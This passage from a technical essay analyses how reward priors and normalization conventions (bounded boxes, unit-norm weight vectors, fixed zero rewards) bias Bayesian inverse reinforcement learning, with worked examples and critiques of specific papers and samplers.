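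Data can overcome this weighting. In the goal example, the demonstrator moves to the goal with probability 0.91, but if five states were equally good, it would move to each with probability at most 0.2. Each recorded move to the same state therefore favors the single-goal description by a factor of about 4.6, and four such moves outweigh the factor of 99. The weighting lasts much longer for states the demonstrator rarely visits, because the record contains little information about how their rewards compare.

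### Where the box puts zero

For a given shape and scale, the box makes the offset uniform on an interval, and no data can change that distribution in the endless ten-state task. The lowest reward equals −Rmax at one end of the interval, and the highest reward equals Rmax at the other. At the center, the lowest and highest rewards are equal in size and opposite in sign. In the goal example, the offset b is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax − 1, so its average is −0.5. The average reward function therefore assigns +0.5 to the goal and −0.5 to each of the other nine states.

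These averages are the same for Rmax = 1 and Rmax = 100, but they depend on the symmetry of the box. On a box from 0 to Rmax, b averages (Rmax − 1)/2, which is 0 for Rmax = 1 and 4.5 for Rmax = 10. If a task can end, such differences can change what an agent does with the inferred reward.

The center depends only on the highest and lowest rewards. Suppose one of the nine ordinary states is a trap, one unit worse than the rest. The lowest reward is now b − 1 and the highest is b + 1, so b averages 0 and the average rewards are +1 for the goal, 0 for eight states and −1 for the trap. Adding the trap has raised the average rewards of the goal and the ordinary states by half a unit each. A noisy demonstrator visits the state with the lowest reward least, so the offset depends on the reward about which the demonstrations contain the least information.

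### What behavior the box makes probable

Lazzati and Metelli argue that a prior meant to be uninformative should make all policies equally likely, and they prove that the box does not. Their results mostly concern rewards that depend on the state and action and lie between −1 and 1. They treat three models of the demonstrator: an optimal one, the soft-optimal one, and Ramachandran and Amir's, in which the demonstrator chooses actions by a softmax over Q∗.

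For the optimal demonstrator, Proposition 3.1 states that in some environment, two deterministic policies are optimal on regions of the box with different volumes. The proof uses two states. In state 1, the first action stays and the second moves to state 2. In state 2, both actions stay. There are four deterministic policies, so if the volumes were equal, each policy would have a quarter of the box. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the policy that takes the first action everywhere is optimal when r₁₁ ≥ r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂, where rᵢⱼ is the reward for action j in state i. That region has volume 8/3, which is one sixth of the box's volume of 16.

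For any discount factor γ, the second action in state 1, which moves to state 2, is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0, only the immediate rewards count and the four policies are equally likely. As γ approaches 1, the probability that moving is optimal approaches 2/3, because moving lets the agent choose the better of two rewards instead of receiving a single one. If state 2 had ten actions instead of two, moving would be optimal with probability 87 percent at γ = 0.9.

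This is a small case of a general pattern. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. When state rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose between two places to settle expects 2/3 per step, while an agent with only one place expects 1/2. The effect would occur without the bounds too. In the two-state example with γ near 1, any prior that draws the rewards independently from one continuous distribution makes moving optimal with probability 2/3, since the highest of three such draws is equally likely to be any of them.

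Whether this counts as a bias is therefore debatable. An observer who knows the environment but nothing about an agent's aims has some reason to expect the agent to head for the place with more choices, and Lazzati and Metelli's criterion rules out that inference.

Proposition 3.2 covers the two noisy demonstrators, and its proof needs only one state and two actions. With a noise level of 1, the rewards that explain a given policy form the line r₁ = r₂ + log(π₁/π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the action probabilities. The part of this line inside the box, measured along one axis, has length 2 for a policy that takes both actions equally often and 2 − log 2, about 1.31, for a policy that takes the first action a third of the time. Both lengths again equal the weight 2Rmax − ρ. For a demonstrator who takes the first action 90 percent of the time, log(π₁/π₂) is 2.2, so the whole line lies outside the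 box and no amount of data can produce a posterior that matches the observed frequencies.

Two further results in the paper limit the claim of bias. The first applies to an optimal demonstrator in a random environment, with transition probabilities drawn uniformly. Averaged over these environments, the box gives every deterministic policy the same volume, because each environment that favors one policy has a counterpart in which the actions swap roles. For the noisy demonstrators, the average volumes can differ.

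The second result extends the criticism to rewards that depend on the state alone, but the result is due more to that restriction than to the box. In a two-state environment where the agent can stay or switch, always switching is optimal only if both states have exactly the same reward. The box gives this event probability zero, as does any other prior with a density. Likewise, in the ten-state task, only ten deterministic policies have positive probability, one for each state that might be best, and the box gives each of them 1/10.

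### Bounding values and advantages instead

Lazzati and Metelli replace the box with sets that treat policies equally. They start from a decomposition of the reward,

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a] + A(s, a),

where V is the optimal value function and A is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and measures how much worse each other action is. For a softmax demonstrator with known β, the policy determines A completely, while V can be any function of the state. The unidentified part of the reward is thus potential shaping with V in the role of the potential. A box on the rewards cuts these directions at different lengths for different policies. The replacement requires |V| ≤ C₁ and |A| ≤ C₂ for constants C₁ and C₂, so it cuts them all at the same length.

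For the softmax demonstrator, the classes have equal volume. The policy fixes A, so the rewards in a class are the images of all functions V in the cube from −C₁ to C₁. The map from V to r differs between policies only by an added constant vector, which shifts the image without changing its size. The same proof works for the soft-optimal demonstrator, with soft versions of V and A.

Both results require C₂ to be large enough to admit the policies in question. For the soft-optimal demonstrator, the condition is C₂ ≥ λ log(1/π_min), where λ is the noise level and π_min is the smallest probability that these policies give to any action. For the softmax demonstrator, Proposition 4.4 states the condition as C₂ ≥ (1/β) log(1/(mπ_min)), where m is the number of actions. This condition is too weak. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, so π_min = 0.1,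 and β = 1. The rarer action has an advantage of −log 9 = −2.20, but the stated condition permits C₂ = 1.61. The set then contains no reward that explains this policy, while a policy that chooses both actions equally often keeps its full volume. Requiring C₂ ≥ (1/β) log(1/π_min) corrects the result.

An optimal demonstrator requires another correction because its behavior also leaves the advantages of the untaken actions undetermined. The map from values and advantages to rewards then multiplies volumes by |det(I − γP)|, where P is the policy's state-transition matrix. Because this factor differs between policies, Lazzati and Metelli use a policy-dependent bound on the values, C₁k, where k = |det(I − γP)|^(−1/n) for n states. The factors cancel, so every deterministic policy has the same volume, (2C₁)ⁿ C₂^(n(m−1)).

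In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 for policies that stay in state 1 and 0.1 for policies that leave it. The set therefore allows values up to 10C₁ if staying is optimal but only 3.2C₁ if leaving is. The tighter limit for leaving exactly offsets the advantage of having two options, so each of the four policies gets a quarter of the volume.

The new sets contain the box when their constants are large enough, but they can also extend far beyond it, although Lazzati and Metelli present them as close in size to the box. For a softmax demonstrator with γ = 0.9, bounds of 10 on values and 20 on advantages allow every reward function in the box from −1 to 1, but also individual rewards as low as −39 and as high as 19.

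### Centroids in closed form

These sets are used to choose behavior in a new environment, possibly with extra constraints such as a cost budget. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods plan with an arbitrary reward from the class, "worst-case" methods minimize the largest possible loss over the class, and "on-average" methods, which include Bayesian ones, minimize the average loss. Worst-case methods need a bound as much as on-average methods do. Lazzati and Metelli show that without one, every policy in some problems has an infinite worst-case loss, so the worst-case criterion can't rank the policies.

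For the average, they extend Ramachandran and Amir's result that one should plan with the mean reward, and show that it still holds under cost constraints. The mean here is the centroid of the rewards that are in the set and explain the demonstrator's policy. It normally takes a sampling algorithm to approximate such a mean, but these sets have a simple one. Since V ranges over a symmetric interval in every state, its average is zero, and only the advantage remains. After positive scaling and an offset, the centroids are:

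| Demonstrator | Centroid reward for action a in state s | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, deterministic | 1 if the demonstrator takes a, 0 if it takes another action, 1/m if it never visits s | None |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a given s) | The demonstrator visits every state |
| Softmax over Q∗ | log π(a given s) − log of the highest action probability in s | The demonstrator visits every state |

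The last two rows also require C₂ to be large enough, as above. In the ten-state example with β = 5, dividing the softmax centroid by β to restore the original units gives 0 for every move to the goal and −0.9 for every other move. This is the canonical representative from the previous section that levelling produces with the policy of always moving to the goal.

Researchers can estimate these centroids from recorded trajectories without knowing the transition probabilities. For an optimal demonstrator, the estimate is exact once the trajectories cover every state the demonstrator visits. This happens with probability 1 − δ after about log(k/δ)/p trajectories, where k is the number of those states and p is the lowest probability that a trajectory reaches any one of them. Estimation for the noisy demonstrators requires more data, in proportion to 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε. Their estimators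 also replace very small action frequencies with a threshold chosen by the researcher, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For an action that never occurs in the record, this threshold acts as a bound on the reward, and the soft-optimal estimate is −4.6 with a threshold of 0.01 and −6.9 with a threshold of 0.001.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a 10-by-10 grid with five actions: four directions and staying put. In the new environment, each direction action moves the agent the opposite way, and in some runs certain cells are off limits. In one simulation, the demonstrator moves right for a few steps and then stops. The policies planned with the centroids closely resembled a "mimic" policy, the one whose state–action frequencies in the new environment come closest to the demonstrator's in the old one. Under both, the agent tries to replay the demonstrated actions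 in the states where the demonstrator took them, but the mimic gives more weight to states the demonstrator visited often, while the centroid weights all visited states equally.

Replaying actions is an odd way to generalize when their effects have changed. Proposition E.1 shows that, for a softmax demonstrator who visits every state, planning with the centroid in any new environment without added constraints reproduces the policy that was optimal in the old one. In the table, every state has an action with reward 0 and no action has a positive reward, so the agent can do no better than to take the demonstrator's favorite action in every state, even if that action now has a different effect.

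Suppose the action for "go to the goal" in the ten-state task is changed to lead to state 1. An agent that plans with the centroid will take that action and remain in state 1 forever. One that plans with the average state-only reward from the box, +0.5 at the goal and −0.5 elsewhere, will look for whichever action now reaches the goal. The second agent can adapt because its rewards are assumed to depend on states alone. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier research found the soft-optimal centroid error-prone in new environments and added assumptions for that reason. They defend the centroid on the grounds that it minimizes the average loss when no such assumption is available.

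### Uniform over which policies?

The replacement sets depend on the environment and on the model of the demonstrator, so they are strange as statements of belief. An observer who watched the same person in two buildings would need two different priors over the same likes and dislikes. Lazzati and Metelli anticipate this objection. They use their prior as a mathematical device to define a criterion between the best case and the worst, without assuming that the true reward is drawn from it. This position is coherent, but it gives up the usual reading of a posterior as a degree of belief.

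Equal treatment also does not carry over to other environments, as the paper shows with another two-state example. In the original environment, both actions in state 1 keep the agent there. In the new one, the second action leads to state 2, and with γ near 1 the agent should stay if the reward for staying in state 1 exceeds the reward in state 2. Under the original box, staying and leaving are equally likely to be optimal. Under the replacement set, built for the first environment with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, the probability that staying is optimal is only 1/3. This is because the set lets the reward for an inferior action fall well below −1, and in the new environment the formerly inferior action may be the only way to stay.

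A deeper problem is that "uniform over policies" needs a reference measure, just as "uniform on the slice" did. For noisy demonstrators, the replacement makes the advantages, and therefore the log odds of the actions, uniform. With one state, two actions, β = 1 and C₂ = 10, the log odds are uniform between −10 and 10. The prior probability that the demonstrator takes the same action more than 90 percent of the time is then 78 percent, compared with 20 percent under a prior uniform in the action probability. Raising C₂ to accommodate more decisive demonstrators increases the first probability further.

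Deterministic policies can be counted, but the count depends on how the environment lists its actions. In the first two-state example, two of the four policies move from state 1 to state 2. If state 1 gets a second, redundant action for moving there, four of the six policies do. Weighting the policies equally, the probability of moving rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the agent can reach no new state. Under the box with γ near 1, the probability is 2/3 in both versions.

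### Soft bounds

Gaussian and Laplacian priors centered at zero also keep rewards from growing without limit, but they make large rewards improbable instead of impossible. In the one-state example with two actions, the reward bounds excluded the demonstrator who takes one action 90 percent of the time. Independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1 give that demonstrator's class 30 percent of the weight of an indifferent demonstrator's class, a difference that ordinary amounts of data easily overcome.

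All three priors depend on the reward vector only through a measure of its size: the largest absolute reward for the box, the root of the sum of squares for the Gaussian, and the sum of absolute rewards for the Laplacian. Writing this size as ‖R‖, the density of a shape u under any such prior is proportional to

∫ ‖u + k‖⁻ⁿ dk,

where k is a constant added to all n entries and the integral runs over all real k. The width of the prior drops out, as Rmax did. The table gives the result for ten states, with the single-goal shape as the unit of comparison. Its last column shows where each prior centers the offset in the goal example.

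| Prior on each reward | Density of five high, five low | Density of one high, one low, eight midway | Ordinary states and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a box | 99 | 1/14 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 | −0.1 and 0.9 |
| Laplacian | 1/2,200 | 1/13 | 0 and 1 |

A Gaussian prior centers the offset at the value that makes the average reward zero. Under a Laplacian prior, the offset's density peaks where the median reward is zero, but its mean is slightly lower and puts the reward of ordinary states between −0.1 and 0, depending on the prior's width.

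These results fit poorly with Ramachandran and Amir's advice to use the box when agnostic, because only the Gaussian, of the three priors, is neutral between shapes. The Laplacian is very well suited to the tasks they suggest it for, in which most rewards are negligible. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the demonstrator's optimal policy is fully known, the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior is the one that Ng and Russell's early algorithm returns.

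Their experiments offer a little evidence on how much the mismatch matters. They drew the true rewards of random environments with 10 to 1,000 states from independent Gaussians, then inferred them under a uniform prior. Although this prior had the wrong shape, the estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies had lower loss. The two methods differ in more than the prior, so this comparison can't isolate the prior's effect. In a separate test on adventure games, the prior that ties neighboring states together did significantly better than both the uniform and the Gaussian prior, which suggests that knowledge about the task helps more than a careful choice among uninformed priors.

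Soft bounds remain in use. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) places independent zero-mean Gaussian priors on the rewards, on the grounds that states with little information should carry no inherent reward. It calls this generally safer than assuming incentives in unreachable states. The reasoning is sensible, but "no reward" is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other states, and the prior affects those too. If the goal example had an eleventh state that the demonstrator could not reach and nobody had observed anything about, its expected reward would be zero under every one of these priors. That is 0.1 above the ordinary states under the Gaussian, but 0.5 above them under the box, which is halfway to the goal.

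## Unit-norm weight vectors

Most tasks have too many states for anyone to infer a separate reward for each. Researchers therefore describe each state by d features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s),

so that only the d weights are unknown. For a car, the features might be its speed, its distance from the edge of the road and its distance from other cars.

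For an optimal demonstrator, whose behavior does not depend on the scale of the reward, the equivalence class of w contains at least the ray from the origin through w. The constraint ‖w‖ = 1 keeps only the point where this ray crosses the surface of the unit ball. Any norm works, including the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), the L2 norm (the Euclidean length), and the maximum norm (the largest absolute weight).

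The weight vector that represents a reward differs a little between norms. A reward that depends on a single feature gets a weight of 1 under L1, L2 and the maximum norm. A reward that weights four features equally gets four weights of 1/4 under L1, 1/2 under L2 and 1 under the maximum norm. Losses measured in units of reward are therefore half as large under L1 as under L2 for the equal-weights reward, but the same for the one-feature reward. The prior that researchers place on the surface, which is nearly always "uniform", has a larger effect.

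### Three versions of the constraint in use

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) seek an upper bound on how much an agent's policy loses compared with the best policy for the demonstrator's unknown reward. Rescaling the reward rescales this loss, so they require the weights to have an L1 norm of 1 (‖w‖₁ = 1). They assume a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work. In their grid experiments, they also draw the true weights from the L1 unit ball. In one experiment, their bound on the 95th percentile of the loss covered the true loss in 98 percent of trials, but the prior was correct by construction.

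The L2 norm appears in Bayesian REX (Reward Extrapolation), a method for learning from ranked demonstrations that Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) also uses this norm, representing the learner's beliefs as a weighted set of points on the unit hypersphere.

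Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, ask people to compare pairs of simulated driving trajectories. Their prior on the weights w is uniform over the (apparently Euclidean) unit ball, ‖w‖ ≤ 1, which they justify by saying that the scale of w does not change a person's preference. This is true of the noiseless teacher in the 2026 paper, whose answer depends only on the sign of w · (Φ_A − Φ_B), where Φ_A and Φ_B are the features of the two trajectories. But Sadigh and colleagues model noisy answers, so the radius of their ball, by capping the reward's scale, also limits how consistent a person's answers can be.

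For each of these three norms, a uniform prior over the ball and a prior uniform by area over its surface give the same distribution over directions. All faces of the L1 ball are the same distance from the origin, as are all faces of the maximum-norm ball and all points of the L2 sphere. The volume of the cone from the origin to a patch of surface is therefore proportional to the patch's area.

### The density of a direction

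Let u be a direction, written as a vector of Euclidean length 1. Along this direction the unit ball of a norm extends to a distance of 1/‖u‖ from the origin. At distance r, a narrow cone around u has a cross-section proportional to rᵈ⁻¹, so a uniform distribution over the ball gives u the density

p(u) ∝ ∫ rᵈ⁻¹ dr = ‖u‖⁻ᵈ/d,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/‖u‖. The density is measured per unit of area on the Euclidean sphere.

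With four features, the one-feature direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has L1, L2 and maximum norms of 1. The equal-weights direction (½, ½, ½, ½) has L1 norm 2, L2 norm 1 and maximum norm ½. A direction's relative density is its norm raised to the power −4, so the L1 ball gives the one-feature direction 16 times the density of equal weights, the maximum-norm ball does the reverse, and the L2 ball gives both the same density. With d features the ratio is d^(d/2), which is 100,000 for ten features.

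Ratios of densities can be misleadingly large, because directions close to a single axis take up little area. A more concrete measure is the prior probability that one weight's absolute value exceeds the sum of the others' absolute values. When it does and the features are binary, that weight's feature determines the sign of every comparison in which the feature differs.

| Uniform prior on the unit ball of | One feature against equal weights, d = 4 | The same, d = 10 | One weight exceeds all others combined, d = 4 | The same, d = 10 |
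|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 16 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 51 |
| L2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Maximum norm | 1 to 16 | 1 to 100,000 | 1/6 | 1 in 363,000 |

Each of the three priors can be produced by drawing a weight vector from a familiar prior and dividing it by its norm. To draw uniformly from the L1 surface, Brown and Niekum draw each weight independently from a Laplacian distribution and divide the vector by the sum of its absolute values. They take this method from a general theorem, under which Gaussian draws divided by their L2 norm are uniform on the L2 sphere. Dividing draws from a box by their largest absolute entry gives the maximum-norm version. Choosing a norm for the feature weights therefore parallels choosing between Laplacian, Gaussian and box priors on state rewards.

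A researcher who has listed many candidate features and expects few of them to matter may well want the L1 prior. But a decision about units is an odd source for that prior, and the usual argument for fixing the scale does not justify expecting sparse rewards.

The prior implied by the normalization constraint has little effect when there are few features and plenty of data. Brown and colleagues tested small gridworlds with four binary features, drawing the true rewards from the L1 ball. With 30 demonstrations, the average policy loss was 0.006 for both ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian REX. It takes more data to overcome a factor of 100,000 in the prior than a factor of 16, particularly for features that rarely vary in the data.

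### Units and correlated features

The L2 norm is neutral only for one choice of features. If a researcher doubles the values of the second of two features, the same reward function has half the weight on that feature. If the new weights are uniform on the circle, the old ones are distributed like the direction of two Gaussian draws with variances 1 and 4. This is the projected prior from the earlier two-weight example, under which the second weight is the larger with probability 70 percent instead of 50.

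More generally, let A be the matrix that converts the old weights into the new ones. A uniform prior on the new L2 sphere gives an old direction u a density proportional to ‖Au‖⁻ᵈ, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. This is the earlier formula with a different norm. Putting a uniform prior on the unit sphere therefore means choosing an ellipsoid, and the units of the features determine its shape.

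Sadigh and colleagues use the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit as one of their driving features. Recording speed in kilometers per hour instead of meters per second multiplies this feature by 3.6², or about 13. If it previously varied as much as another feature, the prior probability that it contributes more to the reward than the other rises from 50 to 95 percent. Sadigh and colleagues and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* both score a learner by the usual measure, the average cosine of the angle between inferred and true weights, and this angle also depends on the units.

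Correlation has a similar effect. If two of three features are exact copies, the reward depends on their two weights only through the sum. Under a uniform prior on the L2 sphere, this sum exceeds the third weight in absolute value with probability 61 percent, and with ten copies the probability is 80 percent. Partial correlation also has this effect. If two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, their sum has three times the standard deviation of their difference, so the sum contributes more to the reward than the difference does with probability 80 percent.

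These effects matter most for learned features, because their scale is partly an accident of training. Multiplying the output of one unit in a neural network by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. Bayesian REX uses the activations of a network's second-to-last layer as features. One of its training tasks, a variational autoencoder, normally includes a penalty that pulls each feature toward a standard scale, which should make the scales less arbitrary.

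However, giving features equal scales at each step would not be enough to equalize their influence, because preferences compare features summed over whole trajectories. For example, two features might both have a standard deviation of 1 at any given step, but one varies independently from step to step while the other varies only between trajectories. After 1,000 steps, the first feature's sum has a standard deviation of about 32, and the second's has a standard deviation of 1,000. If the weights are uniform on the L2 sphere, there is a 98 percent probability that the second feature contributes more to differences in return.

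A more principled constraint is wᵀΣw = 1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. It fixes the standard deviation of the reward. If the prior is uniform after the linear change of coordinates that turns this ellipsoid into a sphere, changing the features' units or replacing the features with independent linear combinations of them has no effect. However, someone must choose the states or trajectories over which to compute the covariance, much as EPIC requires a distribution over states. There may also be too few demonstrations to estimate Σ. Twelve trajectories with 64 features give a covariance matrix of rank at most 11, which leaves the reward's scale undefined in the remaining directions.

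### How Bayesian REX samples from the sphere

By using preferences between demonstrations, Brown and colleagues avoid the planning problem that ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve for every reward it considers. For Atari games, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on 12 ranked demonstrations. The network reduces each state to 64 features. It learns them by predicting the rankings and by four further tasks: predicting which action connects two states, predicting the next state, judging how far apart in time two states are, and reconstructing the state from its features.
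2. Freeze the network, so that the reward is w · φ(s) and only the 64 weights remain unknown.
3. Add up the features along each demonstration τ and store the total, Φ_τ.
4. Pick a random weight vector w of unit length.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, and divide the result by its L2 norm to get a proposal w̃.
6. Compute the ratio of the posterior density at w̃ to that at w. Move to w̃ if this ratio exceeds a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise stay at w. Record the current vector and return to step 5.

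The likelihood in step 6 is a product over all ranked pairs in which trajectory j beats trajectory i,

L(w) = Π exp(βw · Φⱼ) / (exp(βw · Φᵢ) + exp(βw · Φⱼ)),

with β = 1. Each evaluation takes only a few dot products. Brown and colleagues report 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas a single sample by the ordinary method would take more than ten hours of training. Agents that they trained on the posterior mean reward outscored the best demonstration in all five games. The posterior also contains a prior that restricts the return of the worst demonstration, which belongs with the constraints that fix a zero.

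The acceptance rule in step 6 is correct only for symmetric proposals, meaning that the sampler is as likely to propose w̃ from w as w from w̃. On the L2 sphere this is so. A noisy vector with direction v has the form rv for some r > 0, and adding up the Gaussian density over all r gives v the proposal density

q(v | w) ∝ ∫ rᵈ⁻¹ exp(−(r² − 2r v·w + 1)/(2σ²)) dr.

The two vectors enter only through their dot product, so swapping them changes nothing. With no data and a flat prior, the sampler would accept every proposal and eventually visit all parts of the sphere equally often.

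### The same trick with the L1 norm

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version, divided by the L1 norm instead. It stated a uniform prior and used 65 features, σ = 0.005 and the same acceptance rule with no correction. The proposal is not symmetric on the L1 surface because the exponent becomes −(r²‖v‖² − 2r v·w + ‖w‖²)/(2σ²), where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, and vectors with the same L1 norm can have different Euclidean lengths.

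With four features, the one-feature vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has Euclidean length 1 and the equal-weights vector (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) has length ½. The same amount of noise rotates the shorter vector by about twice the angle. A chain therefore moves away from equal-weights vectors faster than from one-feature vectors, and spends more time near one-feature vectors.

For small steps, one can calculate how much more often the sampler visits directions in which the weight vector is longer. Suppose there are no data, so the sampler accepts every proposal. Its typical change of angle is proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the Euclidean length of the current vector. The random walk therefore spreads at a rate proportional to 1/ℓ², and its long-run density is inversely proportional to that rate, so it is proportional to ℓ². On the L1 surface, the vector with direction u has length ℓ = 1/‖u‖₁. The chain therefore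 samples directions with density proportional to ‖u‖₁⁻², whereas a uniform prior on the L1 surface requires a density proportional to ‖u‖₁⁻ᵈ.

The uncorrected chain matches the uniform prior on the L1 sphere for two features, but the two diverge quickly as features are added. With four features, the chain favors a single feature over equal weights 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. With 65 features, the ratio is 65 to 1 instead of about 10⁵⁹ to 1. Larger steps weaken this preference further, because a step much longer than the weight vector makes the next direction independent of the current one. A reader who sees "uniform prior" and "L1 norm" in the workshop paper would therefore expect a strong preference for sparse rewards, but the sampler has hardly any. Its prior is accidentally closer to the uniform prior on the L2 sphere.

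There are several ways to get the intended L1 prior:

- Multiply the acceptance ratio by q(w | w̃)/q(w̃ | w), which takes two one-dimensional integrals per proposal.
- Walk on the L2 sphere as Bayesian REX does, and multiply the posterior density by ‖w‖₁⁻ᵈ.
- Change two weights at a time while keeping the sum of their absolute values fixed.

Brown and Niekum used the last approach in their 2017 paper. For each proposal, their sampler goes through the pairs of weights in turn and moves each pair by a fixed step in a random direction around the diamond |wᵢ| + |wⱼ| = constant. The reverse step is equally likely, so these moves preserve the uniform distribution on the L1 surface.

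Nobody seems to have measured how the missing correction affected the Atari results. The scores changed a good deal between the two versions. In Beam Rider, for example, an agent trained on the posterior mean reward averaged 879 points in the workshop paper and 5,505 in the later one. But the later version also had new features, more sampling steps and the restriction on returns, so one can't attribute the improvement to the norm.

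### Offsets and other directions that unit length leaves open

A unit norm removes one degree of freedom, and the likelihood may have others. Suppose the ten-state task has one indicator feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weight vector is then simply the list of state rewards. Write it as before as R = c + tu, with offset c, scale t and a zero-sum shape u of length 1. Its squared L2 norm is 10c² + t², so the constraint is

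10c² + t² = 1.

For each shape, the rewards with unit norm form a half circle along which c runs from −1/√10 to 1/√10. If β is unknown, all of these rewards belong to one equivalence class.

The uniform prior gives offsets c and −c the same density, so the average offset is zero. In the goal example, the average reward is +0.9 at the goal and −0.1 in each other state, after rescaling so that the two values differ by one unit. A Gaussian prior also centers the offset at zero, since the uniform prior is the Gaussian projected onto the sphere.

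The spread around this center is narrow. Once each reward on the arc is rescaled to a gap of 1, the reward of an ordinary state is −0.1 + T/10, where T follows Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. This reward is negative with probability 83 percent. A user would therefore conclude with fair confidence that the demonstrator dislikes the ordinary states, although the demonstrations contain no evidence either way.

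If β is known, a noisy demonstrator's behavior also determines t, and the constraint leaves only two possible offsets. When the gap is one unit, t² = 0.9 and c = ±0.1. Two unit-length rewards fit: one is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other is 0.8 at the goal and −0.2 elsewhere. They are equally probable, and their average is again 0.9 at the goal and −0.1 elsewhere.

The offset also takes up part of the vector's length, so the constraint does not quite fix the scale of differences between rewards. When β is unknown, the gap between the goal and the other states ranges from 0 to 1.05 along the arc, though it exceeds 0.84 with 95 percent probability. The same happens in the endless gridworlds of Brown and Niekum, where each cell has exactly one of eight terrain features. Adding a constant to all eight weights does not change behavior, but the absolute weights must still sum to 1, so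 the differences between terrains usually have to shrink, and the policy losses shrink with them. Brown and Niekum point out that infinitely many rewards with the same optimal policy remain after normalization.

If no combination of the features is constant across states, changing the weights cannot add a constant offset to the reward, and the reward is zero wherever all the features are zero. The choice of features therefore fixes the offset before anyone chooses a norm.

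The Atari experiments leave many more directions open. The likelihood depends on the weights only through differences between the feature totals of 12 demonstrations, and at most 11 of these differences are independent, so at least 53 of the 64 dimensions have no effect on it. Under the uniform prior, these dimensions hold on average 83 percent or more of the squared length of the weight vector. A game state unlike any in the demonstrations may have large features in these dimensions, and the units of the features then largely determine how much its reward varies across the posterior samples.

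## Fixed terminal and baseline rewards

A researcher can also normalize rewards by setting some of them to zero, instead of bounding them or fixing the length of a weight vector. The researcher can assign zero to an end state (one the demonstrator never leaves), to one ordinary state, or to one action, such as doing nothing, in every state. Each seems to be a harmless choice of origin, like measuring heights from sea level.

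Fixing a reward at zero loses no generality if every equivalence class contains a reward function that satisfies the constraint. If some classes contain no such function, the constraint rules out behavior that the demonstrator might have shown, so it is an assumption about the demonstrator. The table assumes that the actions differ enough in their effects for state rewards to be identifiable up to an offset.

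| What has zero reward | Rewards on states, endless task | Rewards on states, demonstrator can end the task | Rewards on state–action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | Does not arise | Free, and settles the offset | Free, but leaves the potential of every other state open |
| One ordinary state | Free, and settles the offset | Free alone, but a claim if the end state also has zero | Free for a single state–action pair, but leaves most shaping open |
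| A baseline action in every state | Makes every reward zero | Makes every ordinary reward zero | Free, and removes all shaping |

### End states

Suppose the demonstrator in the ten-state task can also leave any state for an end state that gives a constant reward per step forever. Adding the same number to that reward and to the ten state rewards doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, so setting the end state's reward to zero loses no generality. But the reward b of the ordinary states is then no longer arbitrary, because it represents how much better or worse a step in one of them is than a step in the end state.

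The demonstrator of Ramachandran and Amir, with β = 5, γ = 0.9 and a goal worth b + 1, now behaves as follows from any state:

| Reward b of an ordinary state | Moves to the goal | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | Practically never |
| −0.9 | 90% | 1% |
| −1 | 48% | 48% |
| −2 | 1% | 99% |

If there is an exit, the record can therefore distinguish b = 0 from b = −1. The probability of twenty moves without a departure is about 2 in a million if b = −1 and nearly 1 if b = 0.

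However, a record with no departures limits the offset b only from below. A demonstrator with b = 5 also practically never leaves, and its other choices are the same as with b = 0. The likelihood therefore levels off at a positive constant as b grows, so a flat prior on b still gives an improper posterior.

Fixing a second reward at zero is an assumption about the demonstrator's rewards rather than a convention. If state 1 and the end state both have zero reward, state 1 is worth at least as much as leaving, since the demonstrator can enter it, receive zero reward, and then leave. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator enters state 1 at least as often as it leaves. The demonstrator with b = −1 leaves 48 percent of the time and enters state 1 only 0.5 percent of the time. No reward function in the model fits this behavior, and more data only concentrates the posterior on a wrong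 one.

A one-sided reward range has a similar effect. If the end state has zero reward, leaving is never better than staying when all rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and it is always at least as good as anything else when they lie between −Rmax and 0. In the endless task, these two ranges were only different conventions about the offset. Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior lies between 0 and Rmax, so in a task with an exit it rules out any reward that would give the demonstrator a reason to stop.

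Setting the reward of several terminal states to zero adds another hidden assumption when rewards depend on the state alone. If a driving task can end in arrival or in a crash, for example, giving both a reward of zero assumes that the demonstrator is indifferent between them. When rewards depend on state–action pairs, the same convention adds no such assumption, because the reward for the final action can include the difference in value between arriving and crashing.

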